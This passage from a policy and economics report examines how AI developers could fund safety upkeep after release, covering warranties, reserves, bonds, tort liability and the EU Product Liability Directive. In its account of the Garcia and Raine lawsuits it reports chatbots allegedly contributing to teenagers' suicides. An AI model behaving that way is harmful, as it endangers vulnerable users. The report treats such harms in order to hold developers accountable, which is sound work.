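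A fixed set of attacks would also become outdated, and Larkfield could train its classifier to pass that particular test. An independent tester should therefore add new attacks every few months. Larkfield and its customers would probably argue about how difficult the new attacks should be, since the tester could make almost any model fail by choosing only the most effective ones.

A promise to repair is easier to judge. Larkfield would have seven days to block a reported jailbreak and 60 days to fix it properly if the jailbreak works in at least 5 of 50 tries and gives serious help with a listed harm, such as breaking into a computer. The tester would then try 100 reworded versions, so that Larkfield could not pass by blocking one exact sentence. The warranty would also cover patches that break functions the parties listed in advance, which would give Larkfield a reason to release patches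 in stages even with a deadline approaching.

Larkfield would first have to repair the fault. If it missed a deadline, customers could get part of their fees back and leave without paying the rest of any minimum commitment. If the unrepaired fault caused a loss, Larkfield would pay the direct costs, up to ten times the customer's yearly fees. The bank would get $20 million of its $30 million and nothing for lost business. If the yearly chance of such a loss were 1 percent after both sides' precautions, this cover would cost Larkfield an average of $200,000 a year, a tenth of the bank's fees. Larkfield would have to charge for it, and should charge much less to a company that only uses the model to draft advertisements.

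The warranty should last as long as Larkfield sells the model and for two years afterwards, without Google's exception for economic burden. The two extra years need not be very expensive. Larkfield's model breaks even at about $17.5 million of yearly revenue. If Larkfield stopped selling it at that point and revenue fell by half, it would lose about $5 million a year, or $10 million over the two years, which is 1 percent of what the model earned in its best year.

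Cancelling all cover whenever a customer changes the model would be unfair. When a customer has retrained the model or rewritten its instructions, the tester could run the same attack many times on the original. If the original fails about as often as the changed version, the customer's change probably did not cause the fault and Larkfield should pay. Switching off the safety classifier is different, because the customer has removed what Larkfield promised to maintain. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* take a middle course by letting customers lower safety settings where their use requires it, though Google may want to review and approve the result.

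Customers who run their own copies would also have to install patches within a set time. Delta's experience suggests that they need time to test each patch first, so a deadline of 14 days may be more sensible than one day.

Larkfield's hardest risk is that one jailbreak may work against every customer on the same day. If all its customers paid as much as the bank, it would have 500 of them, and their full claims would total $10 billion, so Larkfield would need an overall limit. A limit of $1 billion would pay 50 customers in full, or give all 500 only $2 million each, the same as the ordinary cap. Even $1 billion is more than the $560 million Larkfield has left each year after serving costs and upkeep. A sensible customer would therefore ask whether Larkfield had recorded a reserve for claims and whether an insurer backed the promise.

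## Reserves, deferred revenue and bonds

A reserve is an amount a company records in its accounts for a cost it expects to pay later. It lowers the profit the company reports today but does not oblige anyone to set money aside. A customer who wants to be sure of repairs after Larkfield stops selling its model needs something stronger, such as money in a trust or a bond from an insurer.

### What a company has to record

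US accounting rules treat upkeep in different ways, depending on what the company has promised.

Under ASC 606, the US accounting rule on revenue, a company that sells a product with a promise of support divides the price between the two in proportion to what each would sell for separately. It records the product's share as revenue on delivery and the support's share gradually, as it does the work. Any payment it has received for support it still owes is deferred revenue, which is a liability. The international rule, IFRS 15, is nearly identical.

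ASC 460 covers ordinary warranties, which promise only that the product works as agreed. The company estimates the repair costs and records them as an expense at the time of sale. If a carmaker sells 1,000 cars and expects 20 to need a $500 repair, it records a $10,000 expense immediately. Companies that follow international rules do much the same under IAS 37.

ASC 450 covers losses that may never happen, such as a defeat in court. Apple applies the usual test in its *2025 Form 10-K* (2025). It records a liability when it has probably incurred a loss and can reasonably estimate the amount. If the loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes it in the notes to its accounts and leaves profit unchanged. IAS 37 has a similar test with a lower bar, because "probable" there means more likely than not, while US accountants usually want more certainty. The amounts can differ too. If Larkfield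 expected to lose a lawsuit and thought any sum from $10 million to $30 million equally likely, it would record $10 million under US rules and $20 million under international ones.

The test keeps rare disasters out of the accounts. Even with Larkfield's best level of upkeep, the expected harm from the hospital incident is $10 million a year, but Larkfield records nothing for it until an incident happens.

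A plan to keep red-teaming also creates no liability. Suppose Larkfield's managers intend to spend $6 million a year on testing the model for two years after sales end. If no contract or law requires the testing, the company can cancel the plan and owes nobody anything, even if the board has formally voted for it. The company records the expense only as the testers do the work.

Under IAS 37, a company's published policies or past behaviour can create a "constructive obligation" if they have given other people good reason to expect safety maintenance. A detailed public promise to test every old model until 2029 could qualify, while a general commitment to safety almost certainly would not. Under ASC 606, promises that customers can reasonably infer from what a seller says and usually does also count.

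### Apple's free updates

Apple began selling the iPhone in its 2007 financial year and indicated that it might later add features for free. Under the accounting rules of the time, this meant Apple could not report most of the revenue right away. Apple (2009) explained that it spread the revenue from each phone, and the cost of making it, evenly over 24 months. A phone that sold for $480 would have added $20 a month to Apple's reported revenue, even though Apple had received the money at the start.

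Apple reported revenue of $9.87 billion for the quarter that ended in September 2009. Without the deferral, it would have reported $12.25 billion, according to the company announcement that iClarified (2009) reposted. The $2.38 billion difference is the revenue Apple deferred from new sales that quarter, minus the deferred revenue it recorded from earlier sales.

Apple's *Amendment No. 1 to Form 10-K* (2010) describes a later change in the accounting rules for products that combine hardware and software. The change let Apple value the updates separately, at $25 per iPhone. Under the new rules, Apple recorded $455 of revenue when it sold the $480 phone and the other $25 over the next two years. Apple (2010) revised its results for every quarter from fiscal 2007 through fiscal 2009, although the phones and the cash it had received for them were unchanged.

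Apple had to estimate the $25 because nobody sold iPhone updates separately. It still makes such estimates. Apple's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 describe deferring part of a device's price for services such as iCloud, Siri and Maps, which have no observable price. An AI developer would have to estimate the value of its safety patches in the same way, and a lower estimate would let it report more revenue immediately.

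Apple had $14.9 billion of deferred revenue in June 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), and expected to record 64 percent of it as revenue within a year. This total covers everything customers have paid for in advance, not just device support. Apple can spend the money on anything and does not have to keep it in a fund for support. Owners of old iPhones can count on updates mainly because Apple is very profitable and has $146.5 billion in cash and securities.

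### Larkfield's $6 million

Suppose Larkfield spends a single year selling one-off licences for its model, takes in $1,000 million in revenue, and promises to repair any serious fault that customers report in the two years after sales end. It expects the repairs to cost $3 million a year. If the promise counts as a warranty, Larkfield accrues $6 million at the time of sale, or 0.6 percent of revenue. Its profit after serving costs and other upkeep falls from $560 million to $554 million.

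The promise might instead count as a service. Fixing a jailbreak found next year looks like warranty work, because the weakness is already in the weights, but protection against attacks that nobody has invented yet is more like a subscription. Larkfield's accountants would have to decide from the wording of the contract. If they decided that $10 million of the price was for support, Larkfield would defer that amount and record $5 million of it as revenue in each support year.

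This is how each treatment would change reported profit:

| Treatment | Year of sale | First support year | Second support year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty cost accrued at sale | –$6m | $0 | $0 | –$6m |
| $10m of the price deferred | –$10m | +$2m | +$2m | –$6m |
| No promise, but the same repairs | $0 | –$3m | –$3m | –$6m |

Larkfield's cash flows are the same in every row. Customers pay in the first year, and Larkfield pays its engineers $3 million in each of the next two years. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit has a small reason to prefer the last row and promise nothing.

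Investors can see from the accrual that Larkfield owes the work, and the accrual slightly reduces the profit available for bonuses and dividends. But Larkfield may already have spent all its cash on computing for the next model.

If Larkfield goes bankrupt, the customers' claims usually rank with those of other unsecured creditors, behind lenders who hold collateral. If $100 million is left for $1 billion of unsecured claims, the customers get 10 cents on the dollar, or $600,000, enough for about ten weeks of repairs. They would receive it as compensation, perhaps years later, and by then the engineers who knew the model would have found other jobs. A buyer might take over the business and honour the contracts, though this is more likely for a popular model than for an old one.

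### Nuclear decommissioning funds

A nuclear power station stops earning money when it closes, and its owner then has to make the site safe. This costs hundreds of millions of dollars per reactor. Since 1988, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required owners to show that they will have the money.

The NRC sets a minimum amount. NRC's *§ 50.75 Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* puts it at $105 million, in 1986 dollars, for a large pressurised-water reactor, the most common type in the United States. Owners must update the amount every year, multiplying it by at least

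0.65 × L + 0.13 × E + 0.22 × B

where L, E and B measure how far the costs of labour, energy and waste burial have risen since 1986. If labour cost three times as much, energy twice as much and burial ten times as much, the factor would be 4.41 and the minimum $463 million.

An owner can pay the whole amount before the reactor starts or build up a fund while it runs. Either way, the money goes into a trust or similar account, separate from the owner's assets and outside the owner's administrative control. The owner can also buy a guarantee from an insurer or bank. If the issuer cancels the guarantee and the owner does not find an acceptable replacement within 30 days, the issuer must pay the full amount into a trust before the guarantee expires.

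The NRC's rules let a reactor's owner spend the money in stages. The owner can use 3 percent of the minimum for planning and another 20 percent once the reactor has closed and the NRC has had the owner's plan for 90 days. The owner must submit a detailed cost estimate before spending the rest. Earlier spending requires an exemption. In February 2026 the NRC was considering one that would let Constellation Energy withdraw up to $20 million per unit at its Dresden plant to dispose of old components, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuke Plant Accelerates Radioactive Teardown Green Light* (2026).

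The system has worked fairly well. The NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding* (2026) reports that the funds of 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion at the end of 2024, an average of almost $900 million each, and finds no shortfalls. Misuse appears to be small. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC could improve decommissioning trust fund oversight, OIG reports* describes four violations in 2023 and 2024, in which owners spent a total of $266,000 from the funds on unrelated activities.

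Some closed reactors have less in their funds than the remaining work will cost. The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report Table 2* lists $633 million for Three Mile Island Unit 1 and $892 million of remaining work. The NRC accepts this because the owner does not expect to finish until 2081. If the fund earned 2 percent a year above inflation and the owner spent nothing, the gap would close in about 17 years. A two-year fund for AI upkeep would not have time to grow that much. Fermi 1, an old reactor in Michigan, had $3.1 million for $27.5 million of work, which DTE Energy backs with a $35 million guarantee.

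GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2012) compared the formula for the minimum amount with detailed estimates for 12 reactors and found that it covered only 57 to 76 percent of the cost at five of them. Callan's *Nuclear Decommissioning Trusts* found a larger gap across the industry in 2020, when detailed estimates totalled over $85 billion and the formula gave $44 billion. Most of that difference probably comes from storing used fuel and restoring the land, which the formula leaves out. A fund can therefore meet its legal target and still be too small to cover everything that people living near the plant expect.

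### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Coal companies in the United States must restore the land they mine, and since 1977 federal law has required them to guarantee the cost in advance. The state regulator, or in some places a federal office, estimates what it would spend if it had to do the work itself. As GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) explains, the company can deposit cash or other assets with the regulator, or pay a surety company to promise the money. Regulators can release up to 60 percent of this bond once the company has refilled and regraded the land. They keep some of the rest until plants have grown successfully for five years, or ten in dry areas.

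The law also let states accept a self-bond, which is only the company's own promise to pay. Among other conditions, a company needed a credit rating of A or better, a net worth of at least $10 million, or $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth. But a state might not know what the company had promised in other states, and accounts for past years gave little information about a worsening coal market.

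Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, three of the largest US coal companies, went bankrupt within ten months in 2015 and 2016. Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines’ Self-Bonding* (2016) put their self-bonds at roughly $3.6 billion, based on securities filings. GAO, citing the federal mining office, reported about $2 billion. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* counted $2.4 billion at bankrupt coal companies, out of $3.86 billion nationwide. These large differences suggest that regulators found it hard to keep track of self-bonds.

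Wyoming's experience shows why a regulator may struggle to act in time. In 2015 the state decided that one company no longer qualified for self-bonding and ordered it to replace its $411 million self-bond. The company went bankrupt without doing so. Wyoming then let it keep mining with no valid guarantee, because a working mine could at least earn money for the clean-up. In return, the state got a high-priority claim to $61 million, or 15 percent of the self-bond. The company replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the order.

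The three companies survived bankruptcy and had replaced their self-bonds, or were expected to, by late 2017. A spokesman for the National Mining Association told Courthouse News that GAO had not named a single self-bonded company that defaulted and failed to restore its land. That is a fair reply to the claim that taxpayers paid the $3.6 billion, but it does not show that the promises were safe, because the companies might have closed instead of reorganising.

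Taxpayers and other mine operators fared worse with black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. Some operators undertook to cover the cost of sick miners' benefits themselves instead of buying insurance. When three of them went bankrupt between 2014 and 2016, they had put up $27.4 million in collateral and left an estimated $865 million of benefits to a federal trust fund, according to GAO.

In 2001 the federal government stopped accepting self-bonds for gold, copper and other metal mines on its land. GAO recommended in 2018 that Congress consider ending them for coal as well, and still listed the recommendation as open in February 2026.

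### Bonds that are too small

Real bonds can also fall short. Coal companies forfeited more than 450 guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016. Leaving aside states' pooled schemes, the money covered the cost of restoring the land in 52 percent of cases and fell short in 22 percent. Regulators did not yet know whether it would be enough in the rest.

Mining bonds can fall short because some costs appear after the company can no longer pay. In 2014 Utah recalculated the cost of restoring a mine and asked the operator for $195,000 on top of its existing $445,000 guarantee. The operator had stopped mining in 2012 and gone bankrupt in 2013, and it never paid. Polluted water is a bigger problem. Regulators cannot approve a coal mine they expect to cause long-term water pollution, so the original bond includes nothing for treatment. If pollution appears anyway, it may do so late in the mine's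 life.

Pennsylvania has separate bonds and trusts for treating this water, which may need treatment indefinitely. They are the closest parallel to AI upkeep because the work is continuous. Pennsylvania DEP's *Bureau of Mining Programs July 23, 2026 Update* (2026) lists 69 fully funded trusts with $356.9 million, well above their target. But seven partly funded trusts hold only $56.9 million of the $125 million they need. In December 2015, the partly funded trusts held $62.2 million of $124 million, so the gap has not narrowed in more than ten years.

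West Virginia set its mining bonds at $1,000 to $5,000 per acre in 2001 and had not raised them 20 years later. The West Virginia Office of the Legislative Auditor estimated in *WV Department of Environmental Protection Division of Mining & Reclamation* (2021) that the bonds covered 10 percent of the cost of restoration. Companies that won awards for their restoration work could post smaller bonds. Two such companies abandoned nine sites, for which the state collected $952,880 in bonds and had already spent $4.5 million by August 2019.

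A state fund pays the difference, mainly from a tax of 27.9 cents on each ton of coal, so its income falls as mining declines. Another weakness was that a single insurer had issued 66.9 percent of the state's bonds, including $125 million for a company called ERP, which abandoned its mines in March 2020. State officials feared that collecting on ERP's bonds would bankrupt the insurer and then the fund, so they asked a court to appoint someone to run ERP instead.

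### A bond for AI upkeep

A bond for Larkfield would need to secure a specific duty. The warranty's promise to repair reported jailbreaks within 60 days would work, because an independent tester can check whether Larkfield has kept it.

The bond would be most useful for one-off licences, because customers may keep running their copies after Larkfield closes. If Larkfield hosts the model, it can end most of the risk by switching the model off, so a bond would only have to cover upkeep during the notice period.

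The amount should be what the repairs would cost someone else, as it is for mines. A contractor would have to learn how the model works and might charge $10 million for repairs that would cost Larkfield $6 million. The contractor would also need the weights, the training tools and the old safety tests. Without them, it could do little more than build a filter around the model. Larkfield could leave copies with an escrow agent, a company that holds them until an agreed event such as bankruptcy, but each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft.

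If a surety charged 2 percent a year for a $10 million bond, Larkfield would pay $200,000 a year. Over the year of sales and the two support years, that comes to $600,000, or 0.06 percent of its revenue. A surety that has to pay can normally demand the money back from the company, so a solvent Larkfield would gain nothing by abandoning the work. A cash deposit would tie up the whole $10 million, but it would not depend on a surety staying in business. If Larkfield posted only $1 million in cash and faced no other penalty, it could save $5 million by giving up the deposit and skipping the repairs.

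A regulator or a group of customers should review the amount every year while the model is selling, because Larkfield can still afford to increase it then. The nuclear rule on cancelled guarantees is also worth copying, because a surety is most likely to cancel when Larkfield is in trouble. The bond could shrink by half after the first support year if Larkfield has made its repairs on time.

Small developers would find a bond much harder to afford. Repairs cost about the same no matter how few customers a model has, so a start-up with $5 million in revenue might need the same $10 million bond as Larkfield. If the surety required half of that as collateral, the start-up would have to set aside a full year's revenue.

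Small developers could share the risk through a pool, as coal companies do in some states. Suppose 100 start-ups join, each with $5 million in annual revenue, and five fail each year, each leaving $10 million of repairs. The pool would need $50 million a year, or 10 percent of its members' revenue. Exempting small companies would avoid that cost but leave out the ones most likely to fail. A better rule might depend on what the model can do and how many copies are in use. It would require a bond from a start-up whose model can find weaknesses in hospital computers, but not from one whose model writes advertisements.

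In 1990 the economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings suggested a bond for projects that might do unknown environmental damage. Companies would deposit enough to cover the worst case and get the money back as they showed that the damage would not occur. For its hospital incident, Larkfield would have had to deposit $2,000 million, twice its yearly revenue. Some legal scholars want to require developers of dangerous AI models to carry liability insurance, which would compensate victims after an incident. A $10 million upkeep bond is far cheaper because it pays only for repairs, but it would not cover the hospitals' losses if the repairs came too late.

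## Liability for harm after release

A bond for repairs would pay nothing to the hospitals in Larkfield's incident, but they could sue. Liability funds maintenance indirectly, by giving developers a reason to pay for it. A developer that expects to pay $100 million for an incident should be willing to spend up to $1 million a year to lower the yearly chance of one by a percentage point. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls liability possibly one of the strongest incentives to prevent harm. It adds that federal AI laws are moving slowly, so for now victims mostly have to rely on existing laws.

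### Negligence and strict liability

Larkfield pays under negligence only if it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, whereas under strict liability it pays whenever its model causes the harm, even if Larkfield was careful.

If Larkfield can pay in full and courts make no mistakes, strict liability and negligence lead to the same upkeep. In the formula used earlier, the best amount for society is $36.9 million a year, which leaves $10 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, Larkfield pays for that harm, so it has no reason to spend more or less. Under negligence, if the court treats $36.9 million as reasonable care, spending $1 million less would make Larkfield liable for about $11 million of expected harm, so it meets the standard. The victims then bear the remaining $10 million a year.

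Negligence and strict liability can lead to different decisions about whether to keep a model running. Suppose Larkfield's old model earns $40 million a year after serving costs. Under negligence, Larkfield spends $36.9 million of that on upkeep, keeps $3.1 million and leaves the model on. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $10 million in damages, so it switches the model off to avoid losing $6.9 million a year. Shutting the model down is a good result if customers can easily move to a newer one. If they can't, strict liability may end a service that is worth more to them than they pay for it.

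US courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing the most advanced AI resembles these activities, because it is uncommon and can put others at great risk even when done carefully. The comparison is stronger for a model that can help someone attack a hospital than for one that writes advertisements.

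### When a court cannot see the upkeep

To prove negligence, a victim has to show what Larkfield failed to do, and most of the evidence is on Larkfield's computers. Suppose a court recognises neglect only one time in four. If Larkfield cuts upkeep to $23 million, it faces a 2 percent chance of an incident and $10 million in expected damages, for a combined $33 million in upkeep and damages. Being careful would cost $36.9 million, so Larkfield cuts upkeep.

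Strict liability avoids this problem because the court doesn't need to know how much Larkfield spent. But the victim still has to show that Larkfield's model caused the harm. If only a quarter of victims can trace their losses to the model, Larkfield again expects to pay for a quarter of the harm and spends $23 million.

Courts can see some of a developer's safety maintenance through its records. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs suing OpenAI will demand its red-teaming records and internal safety evaluations, and advises developers that thorough records of repeated testing will help them in court. A developer might respond by paying for work that produces good paperwork. It might also test less, because plaintiffs could use a report of an unfixed fault as evidence against it.

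US evidence rules are designed to avoid penalizing repairs. In federal court, a victim generally cannot use a later patch to prove that the earlier version was defective. California has a similar rule, but its courts do not apply it to strict product liability claims. A developer there may worry that a patch will look like an admission, although leaving the fault in place risks more victims and lawsuits.

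### What US law requires after a sale

The usual starting point is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement is not itself law, and states differ in how much of it they follow.

Section 10 makes a seller liable for harm caused by its failure to warn customers after a sale, if a reasonable seller would have warned them. Four conditions have to hold:

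- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, and they probably don't know about the risk.
- A warning can reach them and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the trouble of warning them.

Larkfield would often meet these conditions. If it discovers a jailbreak that gets its model to break into hospital computers, it can email every business customer the same day, and they can disconnect the model from sensitive systems. It cannot easily warn a hospital that has never used the model but might be attacked with it. A developer that lets anyone download its model anonymously may not know whom to warn.

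A duty to warn is much weaker than a duty to fix. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order made under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or if the seller carelessly carries out a voluntary recall. If courts treated a patch like a recall, Larkfield could warn its customers about the jailbreak and leave it in the model. Starting to patch it would expose Larkfield to more legal risk than leaving it unpatched.

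That rule makes more sense for cars than for hosted models. A car recall is expensive, and the maker gave up control of the car years ago. Larkfield can patch its hosted model for everyone at once, and it supplies the model again every time it answers a request. A victim could therefore argue that the model was defective on the day it caused harm, however safe it was at release. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that AI systems are difficult to judge by one fixed design because they can change after release.

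The victim would still have to show a defect. Although American product liability is called strict, many courts in design cases ask whether the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, which is much of what they would ask in a negligence case. Tort law also rarely compensates purely financial losses, so a bank that loses business after a jailbreak would usually have to rely on its contract.

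### Garcia and Raine

In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's maker, Character Technologies, in federal court. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company.

In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let most of the case go ahead. She treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's answers, but the judge declined to hold at that stage that they were speech. Her ruling does not bind other courts. No jury heard the case, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with several similar suits.

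*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after using ChatGPT. His parents sued that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They allege that OpenAI used technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

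This allegation matters for safety maintenance because it concerns a safeguard the developer could have added. Developers may argue that nobody can trace a harmful answer to a particular part of a model, so there is no faulty design to identify. That argument is weaker when the complaint is about a missing filter, which a developer can add without changing the model's weights.

*Raine* is still pending. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists it among the cases the court considered for joint handling, and in February a judge coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. In July there were about two dozen, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The litigation could last for years. In August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco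 judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in these cases. If the court agrees, the strict product liability claims will probably fail and the families will have to prove negligence. The court had not settled the question when the National Law Review wrote about the cases in May 2026.

Three suits against OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University test whether third parties can recover damages, because the victims had not been using ChatGPT. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports OpenAI's arguments that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information it provided, and that ChatGPT is not a product. If OpenAI wins on the first argument, developers will have much less reason to pay for safeguards against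 misuse.

Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated cases against OpenAI in October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Such suits can pressure a developer even when individual victims cannot afford a lawyer or don't know that a model harmed them.

### The European rule on missing updates

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) largely settles the argument over whether software is a product or a service. It treats software as a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. Makers can be liable without being at fault, but the injured person still has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect.

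Under the directive, a maker normally escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect exists because the maker did not supply an update that was necessary for safety and within its control. Control includes being able to supply the update, so Larkfield could be liable even when the model runs on a customer's machine. It would not be liable if it supplied the update and the customer failed to install it.

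Suppose Larkfield sells a model in 2027, and in 2029 researchers find a jailbreak that makes the model give patients dangerous medical advice. If Larkfield could have fixed this and did not, an injured patient can claim compensation. The right to claim normally expires ten years after the product first went on the market, or 25 years for some injuries that appear slowly. Larkfield cannot exclude this liability by contract, or reduce what it owes an injured person just because an attacker also contributed to the harm.

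The directive also helps claimants when a product's upkeep is hidden from the court. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

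The directive does not require anyone to supply updates, and it covers only some kinds of harm. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for financial losses the agent causes them. Individuals can also claim for damaged private property and for lost data not used for work. Suppose patients' injuries account for $500 million of the $2,000 million hospital incident, and the rest is the hospitals' cost of restoring their systems. Only the patients could claim, so the directive alone would lead Larkfield to spend $23 million on upkeep.

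The new rules apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Older models stay under the previous rules unless someone substantially modifies them, so a developer has less reason to maintain a model it released in November 2026 than an identical one released in January 2027. Free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. In Germany, new rules will cover apps, software and AI systems from December 9, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a company and has to use existing national law.

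### Developers that cannot pay

Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that the company had faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and had serious trouble earning revenue. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but a family may still be able to sue a richer business partner, as Garcia did.

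Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it could cause. If Larkfield has $500 million in assets and an incident does $2 billion of harm, the victims can collect only a quarter of that, even if a court orders Larkfield to pay it all. Larkfield therefore behaves as if it bore only a quarter of the harm, and spends $23 million on upkeep. At that level of spending, the chance of an incident is 2 percent a year. Since each incident would leave $1.5 billion unpaid, the unpaid harm averages $30 million a year.

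Negligence can work better than strict liability here if the court can tell how careful the developer was. The next table again sets reasonable care at $36.9 million.

| Larkfield's assets | Upkeep under strict liability | Upkeep under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000m | $36.9m | $36.9m |
| $1,000m | $30.0m | $36.9m |
| $750m | $27.1m | $36.9m |
| $500m | $23.0m | $23.0m |
| $200m | $13.9m | $13.9m |

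Under strict liability, extra upkeep only makes it less likely that Larkfield will lose its assets. Under negligence, meeting the standard removes the liability, which is worth $36.9 million to Larkfield if it has at least about $736 million in assets. With less than that, it does better by ignoring the standard.

If Larkfield had only $500 million in assets, a court could get it to spend more on upkeep by setting a slightly lower standard. Ignoring the standard would cost Larkfield a total of $33 million a year, so it would meet a standard that required spending $32 million. The chance of an incident would fall from 2 to 0.8 percent. Upkeep and expected harm together would cost $48 million a year, compared with $63 million if Larkfield spent only $23 million on upkeep.

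Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. Larkfield could move a risky old model into a subsidiary with $20 million in the bank, and courts seldom make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts.

The person who misuses a model is often even less able to pay. The Institute for Law & AI warns that victims will get nothing if they can claim only from small, hostile groups with little money. It recommends making developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under that rule, Larkfield would owe damages for the hospital incident even though criminals carried out the attack, though its assets would still limit what it could pay.

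### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, in cases of smaller harm where the developer risked such a disaster.

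Suppose Larkfield's model sometimes helps criminals shut down a single clinic, causing $20 million of harm, and this happens five times as often as the $2,000 million hospital incident. Larkfield could not pay $1,500 million of the larger loss, so punitive damages are set at one-fifth of that amount, or $300 million, for each clinic case. Larkfield then expects to pay as much as if it could cover the hospital incident in full. It would raise its upkeep spending from $23 million to about $37 million, even without counting the clinics' own $20 million claims.

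The calculation depends on knowing how often each event happens, and nobody has good figures for disasters that have never occurred. If the court thought clinic cases were fifty times as common as hospital incidents, it would award only $30 million, and Larkfield would spend about $26 million on upkeep. A mistake in the other direction could bankrupt a careful developer after a minor incident.

Developers could also prevent the small incidents without preventing the large ones. Suppose a $3 million filter stops nine in ten clinic attacks but no attack on the whole hospital network. The filter would remove most of the punitive damages, and Larkfield's other upkeep would fall back to about $26 million. Weil accepts that this could happen, and argues in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that the damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked.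 Courts would then award less for a small incident that a developer can prevent without making a disaster less likely. That would help, but courts would need technical evidence about the link, and developers would have most of it.

The US Constitution may be a bigger obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would be acceptable, and Larkfield's would be fifteen times. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, while Weil wants to use them to charge developers for risk.

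The legal and policy researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. His argument is persuasive where regulators know less than developers about which precautions work. But a disaster may happen without any earlier case in which a court could have awarded damages. According to a Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk by Weil, he also wants strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities.

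### When customers do not install patches

More liability does not always make software safer, because customers also affect the risk. When a hospital leaves its copy of a program unpatched, attackers may use that copy to reach other hospitals. But the hospital pays to test and install the patch, while much of the benefit goes to others.

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) uses an economic model to compare three policies: making a software company liable for customers' losses from attacks, making it liable for what customers spend on patching, and having the government set a security standard. The results depend on how common zero-day attacks are, meaning attacks that exploit a weakness before the company has released a patch.

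| Policy | Zero-day attacks unlikely | Zero-day attacks common |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for losses | Can improve security and welfare | Ineffective |
| Liability for patching costs | Full liability can be best for this policy | Partial liability helps if patching is cheap; ineffective if patching is expensive |
| Security standard | Can be better than either kind of liability | Less effective than partial patch liability if patching is not too expensive |

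The table describes the long run, when the company can invest in more secure software. August and Tunca found that liability for losses did not improve welfare in the short run, when the software's level of security is already set.

August's summary, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, finds that loss liability mostly lowers welfare. The company sometimes invests more in security, but it also raises its price so that fewer people use the product and fewer can claim. Some customers therefore go without useful software.

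Compensation can also give customers less reason to patch, just as a warranty that covered too much of the loss would lead the bank to stop reading its alerts. Larkfield could again set a condition and pay only customers who install patches on time.

Having the developer pay part of the patching cost might work better, but the amounts are large. In the earlier example, the bank spent $50,000 testing each new version. If 500 customers did the same, each patch would cost them $25 million in total. Paying half would give Larkfield a strong reason to make patches easy to test, but also to release fewer of them. August suggests offering a discount to customers who agree to patch.

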